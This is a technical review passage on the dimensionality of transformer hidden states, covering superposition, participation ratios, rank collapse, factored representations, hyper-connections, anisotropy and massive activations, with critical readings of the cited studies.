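Extra dimensions may help a model learn, even if the trained model could make its predictions without them. During training, the error signal at the output has one number per vocabulary token, and the unembedding compresses it to d numbers before it reaches the other layers. Godey and Artzi measured this compression in five model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and found that the part of the signal it removes is 95 to 99 percent as long as the whole signal.

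The figure is less dramatic than it looks. The removed and surviving parts are perpendicular, so when the removed part has 98 percent of the original length, the surviving part still has 20 percent. A random unembedding with 4,096 dimensions and 128,000 tokens would also remove a part with 98 percent of the length. Trained unembeddings do hardly better, although a well-chosen projection could keep much more of the signal.

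Godey and Artzi then trained eight models with six layers and a stream width of 4,096, varying only the rank of the unembedding, from 32 to 4,096. Loss fell consistently as the rank rose. The full-rank model needed only a sixteenth of the training text to match the final loss of the rank-32 model. It also reached a lower loss than the rank-2,048 model, so the earlier threshold of about 1,000 is not a general limit on useful width. That threshold came from training unembeddings on hidden states from already trained models, whereas these models learned their hidden states and unembeddings together.

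A model can fail to learn a language even when it has enough dimensions to represent it. Godey and Artzi trained transformers with a width of 576 on an artificial language in which each text repeats a single token, so two dimensions suffice in principle. The transformers learned the language easily when the vocabulary was small, but failed at every learning rate tried when it contained 131,072 tokens.

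### Superposition

A hidden state has to carry more than information about the next token. It may also represent grammar, topic, speaker and much else, and the number of such features could be far larger than d. Superposition is a way to store them all in directions that overlap slightly.

In the simplest case, two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. This fails only when both features are active. If each is independently active in 1 percent of inputs, both are active in 0.01 percent.

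Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off with a toy model in 2022, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted it to find out how the loss depends on width. Each input x is a list of n feature values. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ and then takes a random value between 0 and 2. Otherwise it is zero. The model compresses the list into d numbers and tries to rebuild it:

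h = Wᵀx, then y = ReLU(Wh + b).

Row i of W is the vector wᵢ, the direction of feature i in the hidden state. Training minimises the squared difference between y and x. The model has no attention and no depth, so it isolates the problem of storing features.

Liu and colleagues controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. Under positive weight decay, the model stored the most frequent features in nearly perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, which they call weak superposition. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the dropped features, so it depends heavily on the data. If frequency falls as 1/rank^1.5, for example, the loss ideally falls only as 1/√d.

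They produced strong superposition by reversing the decay, which pushes every wᵢ towards length one. The model then stores all the features, and the loss comes from their overlaps. Among ν unit vectors in d dimensions, at least one pair must have

|wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((ν − d) / (d(ν − 1))).

For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is √(995,904 / (4,096 × 999,999)), or about 0.016. Two directions with that overlap are within one degree of perpendicular. All pairs can meet the bound only if the number of directions, ν, is at most d(d + 1)/2, which is about 8.4 million for d = 4,096. Random directions also have a typical overlap of 0.016, but the largest overlap among the half a trillion pairs would be about 0.11.

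When ν is much larger than d, the squared overlap is about 1/d, and the toy model's loss also fell as 1/d for many frequency distributions. The loss fell faster only when frequencies dropped more steeply than about 1/rank^1.5.

Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its unembedding vector as that feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d. The loss, after subtracting a constant for the part that does not depend on model size, fell as 1/d^0.91, close to the predicted 1/d.

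The agreement is encouraging but not decisive. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so finding this value does not show that training arranged the directions in any special way. Larger models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth could explain part of the fall in loss.

### Stored features and active features

Storing a million directions is easier than reading them when many are active. Suppose 100 features are active, each with a value of 1, and a later block reads an inactive feature by projecting the hidden state onto that feature's direction. The 100 overlaps, each about 0.016 in size, add up like random numbers, giving an error of about √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. With 1,000 active features, the error is about 0.5, half the value of an active feature.

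*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) showed that this interference determines how many features the toy model stores. The experiments used 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow models stored only some of these equally useful features, but always more than they had dimensions. The stored fraction rose smoothly with width, reaching 100 percent at a critical width. Dropping a feature adds a fixed amount of error, while storing it adds interference that shrinks as the width grows, and the two are comparable at the critical width.

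With n features, of which an average of E are active at once, the critical width grows as E × ln(n/E), up to a constant factor. If we ignore the constant, a million features with 100 active would need about 920 dimensions, and ten million with 100 active would need about 1,150. The required width therefore depends far more on how many features are active together than on how many exist. Above the critical width, the loss again fell as 1/d.

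Overlaps also connect unrelated features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) calculates the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs in a one-layer transformer with a width of 256. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. The token "IN" had its strongest direct output connection to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other contributions to the logits usually outweighed this connection, so it did little harm.

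Removing the 70 percent of connections with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1 nats. That still leaves about 50 million connections, and the experiment does not show that the model could work with fewer than its 256 dimensions.

### What superposition implies for the spectrum

We can calculate the participation ratio that superposition should produce. Suppose a hidden state is a sum of features along unit vectors, h = Σ xᵢwᵢ, and the features vary independently with variances sᵢ. The covariance matrix is then

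C = Σ sᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ.

The participation ratio is the squared trace of C divided by the trace of C². The trace of C is Σ sᵢ, and the trace of C² is the sum of sᵢsⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all pairs, including each feature paired with itself. If the directions are random, the squared overlap averages 1/d for different features and is 1 for a feature with itself. For large d, this gives

1/PR ≈ 1/d + 1/K, where K = (Σsᵢ)² / Σsᵢ².

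K is the participation ratio of the feature variances. When K is much larger than the width d, the spectrum is nearly flat and its participation ratio is close to d. When K is much smaller than d, the spectrum's participation ratio is close to K. In the toy model, the variance of a rare feature is roughly proportional to its frequency, so K depends on how unequal the frequencies are. The table gives the results for a million features in 4,096 dimensions.

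| Variance of a feature | K | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all features | 1,000,000 | 4,079 |
| Falls as 1/√rank | 278,000 | 4,036 |
| Falls as 1/rank | 126 | 122 |
| Falls as 1/rank^1.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

If all features have equal variance, their number hardly affects the participation ratio, which is 3,935 for 100,000 features and 4,094 for ten million. Unequal variances affect it much more. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies fall roughly as 1/rank. If feature variances fall at the same rate, the participation ratio is only 122, or 3 percent of the width.

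All 4,096 dimensions are in use in that case, because the 900,000 rarest features supply 16 percent of the variance and spread it almost evenly over every direction. But a model with only 122 perpendicular features of equal variance, and nothing in its other 3,974 dimensions, would have the same participation ratio. The participation ratio therefore does not measure the number of features, and a low value does not show that a model has unused capacity.

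Real hidden states will not follow the formula exactly. Features that tend to occur together add covariances, and the feature directions a model learns may not be random. Guo and colleagues found that frequent features overlap less with others and have shorter vectors, which would flatten the spectrum somewhat. In Liu and colleagues' strongly superposed models, frequent features had longer vectors, which would make the spectrum steeper. The formula also does not apply to factored representations, in which independent properties of the text occupy separate perpendicular subspaces. We also cannot infer unequal frequencies from a steep spectrum, since a few massive activations can also produce a steep spectrum.

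### Rank collapse in pure attention

Superposition gives a reason to expect hidden states to spread over all d dimensions, but a theorem about attention suggests the opposite. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas proved in 2021 that in a network with only attention layers, the hidden states of all the tokens in a text converge to the same vector as depth increases, so the matrix of those hidden states approaches rank 1. Their network has no feed-forward blocks. It also has no residual connections, so each layer replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it.

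This happens because an attention head gives each token a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it attends to, and repeated averaging shrinks the differences between tokens. Suppose a text has two tokens. The first attends only to itself, the second divides its attention equally between the two, and the head copies the vectors unchanged. Each layer then halves the gap between the two hidden states, so after ten layers the gap is about a thousandth its original size.

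Dong and colleagues' theorem describes an even faster collapse, because every token in their network can attend to every other. As the hidden states become more similar, the attention weights even out and all tokens receive nearly the same average. In the two-token example, the first token cannot attend to the second, as in the language models discussed here, and the gap shrinks by a constant factor.

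When residual connections are added to the example, the first hidden state doubles at each layer while the gap grows by half, so the gap shrinks by a quarter relative to the first hidden state. After ten layers, the relative gap is about 6 percent of its original size. If the head instead writes minus half of what it reads, the first hidden state halves at each layer and the gap shrinks by only a quarter, so the relative gap grows by half. Residual connections therefore make collapse avoidable, but whether it happens depends on the weights the model learns.

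Feed-forward blocks apply the same function to every token, so they cannot separate two identical hidden states. They can enlarge a small difference, though, and Dong and colleagues' bound allows slower convergence when they do. Because the function is nonlinear, it can also raise the linear dimension by bending a line of hidden states into a curve that extends in more directions.

The theorem concerns the tokens within one text. Hidden states from different texts can converge to different vectors, so a spectrum calculated from many texts could stay broad even if the hidden states within each text had all converged to one vector. In the two-token example, however, the second hidden state converges to the first, so if every text started with the same marker, pure attention of this kind would also remove the differences between texts.

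## Models trained on data of known dimension or with altered geometry

Theory alone cannot predict the spectrum of a trained language model, because the spectrum depends on the learned weights and on features of the text that nobody can list. Researchers can avoid having to list those features by training small models on artificial data of known dimension. They can also train a model on ordinary text, but make one change that alters the shape of its hidden states. They can then compare it with unchanged models to find out what the change caused, which they cannot learn by measuring a single finished model.

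### One hidden process

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, trained one-layer transformers of width 64 on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between states an observer cannot see. The process has three states and three tokens. At each step it stays in its current state or moves to another, then emits a token. The most likely token is different for each state.

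To predict later tokens as well as possible, an observer needs only the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Suppose the process has three hidden states, stays in its current state 70 percent of the time, moves to each of the others 15 percent of the time, and emits the current state's favoured token 60 percent of the time. If all three states are equally likely at first, seeing the first state's favoured token changes the probabilities to (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Seeing it again changes them to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13). The three probabilities always sum to one, so two determine the third, and every possible set is a point on a triangle.

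The trained models reproduced this triangle in the residual stream, but the variance of the activations did not fit exactly into two dimensions. With the settings above, the final hidden states needed three principal components to cover 95 percent of the variance. Across the four settings that Piotrowski and colleagues tabulate, the count ranged from one to six. The highest count came from a process that changes state at every step, so an earlier token's effect on the prediction switches sign with each step. Attention weights cannot be negative, so the model needs two heads to produce this alternation, which may explain the extra components. The dimension of the prediction problem is therefore a good but inexact guide to the number of components needed.

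### Five processes at once

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five processes in parallel, each of which needs two numbers. Three were versions of the three-state process, and the other two had four possible outputs each. They combined the five outputs into a single token and gave each of the 432 possible combinations its own arbitrary number, so nothing in the input indicated that the tokens had parts.

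A model could track the processes with either a joint or a factored representation. For two three-state processes, a joint representation stores a probability for each of the nine pairs of states, which takes eight dimensions because the probabilities sum to one. If the processes are independent, the probability of a pair is the product of two separate probabilities, so a factored representation stores only those, using two dimensions per process, or four in total. Each additional three-state process triples the number of joint states but adds only two dimensions to the factored representation. For five processes, the joint representation needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while the factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10.

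Both representations have an intrinsic dimension of 10, since ten numbers determine all 243 probabilities. In the joint version, the points lie on a ten-dimensional surface that curves through 242 linear dimensions. Principal component analysis can distinguish the two representations, but an ideal estimator of intrinsic dimension would return 10 for both.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 120 and counted the components that covered 95 percent of the variance after the last block. The count started at about 100, fell below 10 early in training, and settled at 10 or 11. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions, more than the model had, so this result alone could reflect a lack of room. A model of width 480 had enough room for the joint representation and also settled close to the factored one. In this experiment, the structure of the data determined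 the dimension, and most of the added width went unoccupied.

The five processes also occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. When Shai and colleagues varied each process in turn and held the other four fixed, the dimensions needed for the five processes added up to 14, while the combined data needed 12. This arrangement differs from superposition, which works best when few features are active at once. Here all five processes are active at every token, so any overlap between their subspaces would cause constant interference.

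### When the processes are not independent

The factored representation remains exact under some kinds of dependence between processes. In one experiment, each process's behaviour depended on the outputs of earlier processes in a chain, and the dimension still settled at 10. Each token reveals all five outputs, so an observer can account for the dependence and still update the probabilities for each process separately.

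Noise breaks this separation. Suppose two processes each have two equally likely states, A and B, and the token names both states but has a 50 percent chance of being random. After the token "AA", the pair AA has a probability of 62.5 percent, and the other three pairs have 12.5 percent each. Each process separately has a 75 percent chance of being in state A, and multiplying these gives 56 percent for AA instead of 62.5. Because the token is informative about either both processes or neither, the probabilities for one process depend on the state of the other, and a factored representation loses this dependence.

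Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1 and 50 percent of the tokens with random ones. At every noise level, the dimension fell to about 10 within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5 percent noise it stayed close to that level, and with 10 percent or more it later grew as the model learned the links. They interpret the early fall as a built-in preference of transformers for factored representations. It could also be a more general effect of training, in which a network learns the most useful information first and the finer corrections later. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less sharp pattern. One of width 32 needed about 10 components and one of width 64 about 16.

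The experiment measured variance and did not remove the remaining directions, so they may still have affected the output. The count of 10 also does not suggest that a model of ordinary text should have a low dimension, because nobody knows how many roughly independent factors natural language has. If there are thousands, the same tendency to factor would use all of the stream's dimensions.

The layer where the dimension falls can also vary. In the undergraduate thesis *Understanding Residual Stream Compression, Expansion, and Complexity Through Erank*, Kang (2026) trained small transformers on modular addition and found that the effective rank of late layers fell as the models began to generalise. When Kang froze the first layer so that it could not compress the stream, later layers compressed it instead, and the model still generalised.

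### Changing the geometry of models trained on text

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, a width of 768 and 125 million parameters) on about 9 billion tokens of web text, and repeated each kind of training with several random seeds.

Five of the nine ordinary runs produced usable models. In these, the participation ratio fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. It averaged 24, or 3 percent of the width, over layers 0 to 6, which are roughly what Oskin calls the concept phase. The four failed runs differed from one another. In one, the participation ratio was between 1 and 5 in the early layers, and in another it exceeded 130 in the middle.

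Oskin also passed each block's update through the unembedding and measured the angle between the result and the model's final logits. For attention updates, the angle was between 75 and 96 degrees at every layer. For feed-forward updates, it was near 85 degrees through most of the network and fell to about 55 degrees at the end. Oskin concludes that the unembedding discards the perpendicular updates, but the angles do not establish this, because an update can be perpendicular to the final logits and still raise or lower many individual logits.

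A second test provides stronger evidence that the position of these updates matters. Attention heads copy information between tokens as vectors called values. Oskin rotated these vectors towards the read-out, the directions along which the unembedding reads the answer. A 10-degree rotation raised the loss 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size, and a 20-degree rotation raised it 84 times as much. At 40 degrees the ratio was only 16, because random rotations of that size also raise the loss a lot.

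In a control, each token kept its own rotated value instead of receiving an average over several tokens. The ratios for 10 and 20 degrees then fell to 1.05 and 1.14, so the extra damage came from mixing values across tokens. Oskin infers that attention avoids the read-out because averaging there would blur together the predictions for different tokens. If so, directions that contribute little to the current prediction can still be necessary.

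Oskin then added a penalty that trained the decoded hidden state at each layer to point in the same direction as the final logits. Another penalty trained the first six layers to be perpendicular to the final logits and the last six to align with them. Some of these two-phase models also had a fixed, untrained rotation of the residual stream halfway through the network. The table shows averages over usable models, with ranges in brackets. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

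| Training | Usable seeds | Participation ratio, layers 0–6 | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 24 | 26.6% | 19.2 |
| Every layer pressed onto the read-out | 6 of 15 | 14 (9–21) | 25.8% | 19.5 |
| Two phases, no rotation | 2 of 8 | 4 and 22 | 16.1% and 23.7% | 33.0 and 20.6 |
| Two phases, dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 54 (42–64) | 25.7% | 19.3 |
| Two phases, sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 30 (17–56) | 26.0% | 19.2 |

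Aligning every layer with the read-out cut the participation ratio from 24 to 14. Perplexity and scores on LAMBADA and BLiMP, a test of grammar, stayed within the range of the ordinary models. This does not show that the ordinary models had ten unused dimensions. In the altered models, feed-forward blocks raised the correct answer's logit by a total of 9,103, compared with 255 in ordinary models, and attention lowered it by 8,113. Such large opposing updates could add variance along a few directions, which would lower the participation ratio even if the other directions carried as much information as before.

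The penalty's form also mattered. When Oskin instead trained every layer's predicted probabilities to match the model's final ones, quality fell steadily as the penalty grew stronger, and LAMBADA accuracy eventually dropped to 14.2 percent.

The two-phase penalty without a rotation usually failed. Six of eight seeds diverged, and one of the two that finished had a participation ratio near 2 in its first four layers. Adding the dense rotation, which mixes all 768 coordinates, produced usable models from seven of eight seeds and roughly doubled the participation ratio compared with ordinary training. The rotation preserves the participation ratio, so the increase must come from what the layers learned.

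The sparse rotation swaps coordinates in pairs and flips one sign in each pair, which the surrounding weights can almost completely undo. Comparing the two rotations is more informative than comparing either with ordinary training, because both groups had the same penalty. The participation ratio averaged 54 with the dense rotation and 30 with the sparse one, although the ranges overlap, and quality was about the same. Quality was also similar across 25 runs using 13 different rotations.

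Oskin also suggests that supplying a rotation makes training more reliable, but the evidence for this is weaker. All four failures among the 18 ordinary and sparse-rotation runs were in the ordinary group, which would happen about 4 percent of the time if the two methods were equally reliable. The ordinary runs also failed more often than those in earlier work Oskin cites, where about one in ten runs of the same model diverged early in training.

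Models of this size performed nearly the same on these tests with average participation ratios from 14 to 54, so a higher ratio is not in itself a sign of a better model. But the tests cover only prediction and grammar, and a larger model or a harder task might depend on directions that made no difference here.

### Wider streams at little extra cost

A more direct way to test whether width is scarce is to add more of it. Inverse-width scaling is hard to test on existing model families because their wider models also have more layers and parameters. Hyper-connections avoid most of this problem. As *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) explains, they replace the residual stream with n parallel streams of width d, while the attention and feed-forward blocks keep inputs and outputs of d numbers. In the simplest version, each block F reads a weighted sum of the streams and adds its output to each stream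 with a separate weight:

u = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, then xᵢ′ = xᵢ + bᵢF(u).

The model calculates the weights a and b from the current streams, which requires little computation compared with the blocks themselves.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, trained models with 430 million parameters on 50 billion tokens. Going from one stream to four lowered the loss from 2.071 to 2.035, or about 3.6 percent lower perplexity. Going from four to eight lowered it by only 0.003. *xHC* (2026) reports a similar plateau in a model with 2.5 billion parameters, where going from 4 streams to 16 lowered the loss by 0.006 and required 32 percent more computation.

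Li and colleagues attribute the plateau to the blocks, which still read one vector of d numbers and write one, however many streams there are. The plateau could also mean that a model has little use for more than four streams. Li and colleagues divided the attention heads or neurons of each block into eight groups, without changing the total number of heads and neurons. Each group reads its own weighted sum of the streams, and each stream combines the groups' outputs with its own weights.

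| Streams | Loss with one group per block | Loss with eight groups per block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.071 | – |
| 4 | 2.035 | 2.016 |
| 8 | 2.032 | 1.997 |

With eight groups, doubling the streams from four to eight lowered the loss by 0.0195, about seven times as much as before. Extra storage is therefore useful once the blocks can reach it. But moving to eight groups also lowered the loss by 0.019 when the number of streams stayed at four, so better access helps even without more storage. More than half of that gain depended on also letting the reading and writing weights be negative; without negative weights, the loss fell by only about 0.008. The gains continued in a model with 13 billion parameters, where the loss fell from 1.705 with one stream to 1.678 with four streams and the new access. Ordinary models are estimated to need about 35 percent more computation to reach the same loss.

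*xHC* addresses the same limit by giving the streams more varied information to store. After each feed-forward block, the model also writes summaries of the block's outputs for nearby tokens. In a model with 10 billion parameters, the loss was 2.029 with one stream, 2.004 with 4, 1.998 with 16, and 1.984 with 16 streams and the summaries. The summaries could help without extra streams, but their benefit grew with the number of streams, as we would expect if the extra streams had been storing near-copies of each other. In a model with 18 billion parameters, the average score on 12 benchmarks rose from 40.6 with one stream to 44.8 with 4 and 48.8 with the full 16-stream design. That design added about 4 percent to the training computation but moved roughly twice as much residual-stream data through memory as the 4-stream version.

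Mak and Flanigan (2025), in *Residual Matrix Transformers*, replaced the residual stream with a matrix that can grow without enlarging the blocks. Their model matched an ordinary transformer's loss with 58 percent less computation and 25 percent fewer parameters. They changed both the size of the stream and the way blocks read from and write to it, so this comparison does not separate the two effects.

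Extra streams could also help a model that has unused dimensions. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that an ordinary stream adds every update with the same weight, so later updates are smaller relative to the growing total. Several streams can keep different mixtures of early and late updates, so a block can more easily recover the one it needs. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) lists more stable training among the benefits of hyper-connections.

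Li and colleagues tested a related method, in which each block attends to the outputs of earlier blocks. It reached a loss of 2.032, the same as eight ordinary streams. Easier retrieval can therefore bring a similar gain. However, the stored outputs also add memory, so the result does not rule out a shortage of space.

The softmax bottleneck cannot explain the gains in the 430-million-parameter models. Li and colleagues add the streams together before the unembedding, so the logits still have rank at most d. The gains must come from what the blocks can store and retrieve before that sum. The lower loss with more streams does not show whether the single stream had run out of dimensions. One test would be to split a stream of the original total width into several parts and give the blocks the same flexible access to them. If most of the gain remained, width would not have been the main constraint.

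## How a few directions come to dominate similarity and variance

Many low counts of effective dimension in trained language models occur because a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values, some at every token and some at only one or two tokens in a text. Researchers noticed the effect on the similarity between words before they noticed the effect on variance.

### Why unrelated words looked alike

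Ethayarajh's *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) compared the hidden states of randomly chosen words in GPT-2, BERT (a model that fills in missing words) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). In nearly every layer, the hidden states pointed in similar directions, and their similarity generally rose with depth. In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity between two random words was almost 1. Ethayarajh described the hidden states as lying in a narrow cone.

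In the same year, Gao and colleagues proposed that the cause was how models learn rare words. During training, each prediction moves the unembedding vector of every wrong token i by −ηpᵢh, where h is the hidden state, pᵢ is the probability the model gave that token and η is the step size. A rare token is almost always a wrong answer, so nearly all the updates to its vector push it away from the hidden states. If the hidden states have a direction in common, the vectors of rare tokens all move the opposite way and end up pointing in similar directions. Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so their input vectors cluster too. This explanation accounts for similarity between vocabulary vectors better than for similarity between hidden states deep in the network.

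Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a simpler pattern by splitting the cosine similarity of two hidden states u and v into one term per coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|).

They averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. If the narrow cone involved all 768 coordinates equally, each would contribute about 0.13 percent of the total. The table shows the most anisotropic layer of each of four transformers, along with Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers.

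| Model | Mean cosine similarity | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% |
| BERT | 0.51 | 88% | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 66% | 95% |
| XLNet | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 8% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 30% |

One coordinate in XLNet's final layer has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Suppose points have one coordinate fixed at 180 and 767 others that vary independently around zero with that standard deviation. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of points is then 180² / (180² + 767 × 0.77²), or about 0.99, although the points spread evenly over 767 of the 768 dimensions.

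A fixed offset like this raises every similarity by about the same amount, so it doesn't necessarily change which pairs look most alike. In real models the extreme coordinates also vary, which changes the ranking. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed one coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the new similarities explained only 3 percent of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82 percent with one coordinate removed and 23 percent with three removed.

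The extreme coordinates mostly reflected position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the hidden states of first tokens had a mean pairwise similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens at other positions. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layer of GPT-2 or XLNet hardly changed the predicted probabilities. The mathematics of the transformer does not favour particular coordinates, as Caples and Neuhaus point out in an online post, so the outliers probably arise in training. They also discuss the hypothesis, mentioned earlier, that the Adam training algorithm causes them.

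### Whether anisotropy is inherent, and whether it does harm

*Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) argues that the high similarity may come from self-attention itself rather than from a few learned coordinates, which a different training method might avoid. High similarity also appeared in language models that build their inputs from characters, where rare words should matter less, and in transformers for data other than text. The paper proposes that a head needs a sharp attention pattern to pick out one token, and that producing this pattern with a softmax distorts the hidden states. The evidence for this explanation comes from untrained layers, so it does not show how much training contributes.

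*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares measured similarities with those expected by chance. Two random vectors from an isotropic Gaussian have a cosine similarity above 0.41 about 5 percent of the time in 16 dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the 5 percent threshold falls to 0.06, so even an average similarity of 0.3 is a strong departure from isotropy in a wide model. Average similarities in trained transformers are far above these thresholds.

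The dominance of one direction in the variance, however, is learned. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along PC1 in three randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M, a small model with a width of 768. It was between 3.7 and 5.0 percent at every layer. After training, it exceeded 90 percent in several layers. These results do not contradict the claim about untrained attention, because Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean, and cosine similarity depends largely on the mean. The architecture may well favour a shared offset.

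Early researchers treated anisotropy as a defect that limited what hidden states could express. Gao and colleagues added a penalty on mean cosine similarity during training and reported modest gains. Rudman and Eickhoff later found that this penalty moved the mean of the hidden states without making their variance more even, so the gains are weak evidence that isotropy helps. They then fine-tuned three models on nine tasks with a penalty that could raise or lower IsoScore directly. Making the variance less even improved performance on most tasks, and making it more even reduced performance on nearly all of them.

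One reason may be that useful structure is anisotropic. If a model places two kinds of text in well-separated clusters, the variance will be larger along the line between the clusters than in other directions, and a linear classifier needs that separation. Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments concern fine-tuning, so they do not show what would happen if a model were trained with even variance from the start. Anisotropy clearly harms comparisons of raw hidden states by cosine similarity, and simple corrections such as standardising each coordinate help. There is much less evidence that it harms a model's own predictions.

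### Word frequency and the direction of gradients

In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism involving word frequency. They tracked token embeddings across training checkpoints after the initial warm-up and measured each embedding's distance from its own average position. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average positions, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. The pattern was weaker in one EuroBERT model (−0.2) and absent in the other (0.1).

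They then assume that vectors with related meanings lie on a gently curved surface, which is almost flat close to any point. On a circle of radius 1, for example, a point 0.1 along the curve is 0.005 away from the tangent line. Tokens that stay close together therefore differ mainly along the tangent directions and very little along the directions in which the surface bends.

The gradient of a weight matrix is the error at its output multiplied by the vector at its input. In the circle example, weights that read the tangent direction therefore receive updates about 20 times as large as weights that read the perpendicular one. The model becomes more sensitive to the tangent direction, so later errors depend more on it, and the imbalance can reinforce itself. Bernas and colleagues suggest that this process creates anisotropy early in training, and that later updates are too small to undo it.

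They tested the idea on ten models. For each layer and a set of chosen tokens, they found the few directions along which early hidden states varied most, then compared the size of the gradient along those directions with its size along an equal number of perpendicular ones. Early in training, the gradient was often at least ten times as large along the high-variance directions. This ratio usually fell later, to below two at the last layer of both EuroBERT models, but it rose in most layers of the French model ModernCamemBERT.

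The test supports the mechanism only weakly. Because the gradient contains the input vector as a factor, it tends to be larger along directions where the input varies more, whether or not hidden states lie on a curved surface. Bernas and colleagues also showed that removing the high-variance directions from the gradients usually made the gradients more isotropic, but removing the largest directions from almost any uneven spectrum would do that. The results are consistent with training amplifying directions that already vary a lot, but they do not explain why one direction should hold more than 90 percent of the variance.

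### Massive activations and attention sinks

Massive activations explain why a few directions dominate similarity and variance. Sun and colleagues described them in 2024 as single entries of a hidden state that are thousands of times larger than typical ones. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) summarises what later work established. The same few coordinates take these values whatever the text, usually at the first token or a delimiter. The values appear within the first few layers and stay almost constant through most of the network. Setting even the largest few to zero makes the model's performance collapse. But Timkey and van Schijndel saw almost no effect from zeroing extreme coordinates in the final layer, perhaps because no attention block comes after it.

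Attention blocks appear to depend on massive activations because each head's attention weights must sum to one. A head with nothing relevant to read must still put that weight somewhere, and many heads put most of it on the first token. That token's value vector is close to zero, so these heads add almost nothing to the stream. Researchers call a token used this way an attention sink. A massive activation makes a token suitable for this role because normalisation turns a hidden state with a few enormous entries into nearly the same vector for every text, which gives all later heads a fixed target.

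Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that massive activations, attention sinks and low effective dimension appear at the same layers. In Pythia 410M, all three appeared at layer 5 regardless of the input. Across the main models tested, layer-to-layer changes in the length of the first token's hidden state had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in the entropy of the spectrum, and 0.58 with changes in the share of heads that used the first token as a sink. In Gemma 7B, the first token's hidden state is instead long from the start, and a similar imbalance arises as the other hidden states shrink.

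Researchers still disagree about whether models need massive activations. Changes to the attention mechanism can shrink them with little or no loss in language modelling performance, which suggests that they are a side effect of the architecture. Other researchers argue that attention sinks stop attention from averaging tokens together too much, or that some computations provably require sinks. Attention sinks and massive activations are also partly separable, since one modified softmax removes the sinks but not the massive activations.

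Vemula tested one version of the side-effect hypothesis, that these outliers develop because a single stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. Vemula split the stream into a scratch part, which blocks could overwrite, and a protected part, which alone fed the unembedding. At 290 million parameters, the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one was 28 in an ordinary model and 7 in the protected part. But the outlier did not disappear, and the ratio of its size at the first token to its average size was 3.4, up from 1.0 in the ordinary model. Vemula concludes that the outlier probably serves a function.

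The experiment shows that the outlier is persistent, which is a weaker result. Another version of the model normalised the query and key vectors in attention, which cut the ratio to 6.8 and almost removed the outlier from the first token. All versions still reached about the same perplexity. The ordinary model's outlier was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it was not a typical massive activation.

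### How one token can dominate the spectrum

The lower bound given earlier for the top direction's share is a special case of a theorem by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. Take the matrix X of all hidden states in a text, without subtracting the mean. As before, M is the squared length of the first hidden state, x₀, and R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. If θᵢ is the angle between xᵢ and x₀, define

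α = (1/R) Σ |xᵢ|² cos²θᵢ,

where the sum leaves out the first token. The number α runs from 0, when every other hidden state is perpendicular to the first, to 1, when all lie along the same line. The theorem states that the largest singular value of X satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

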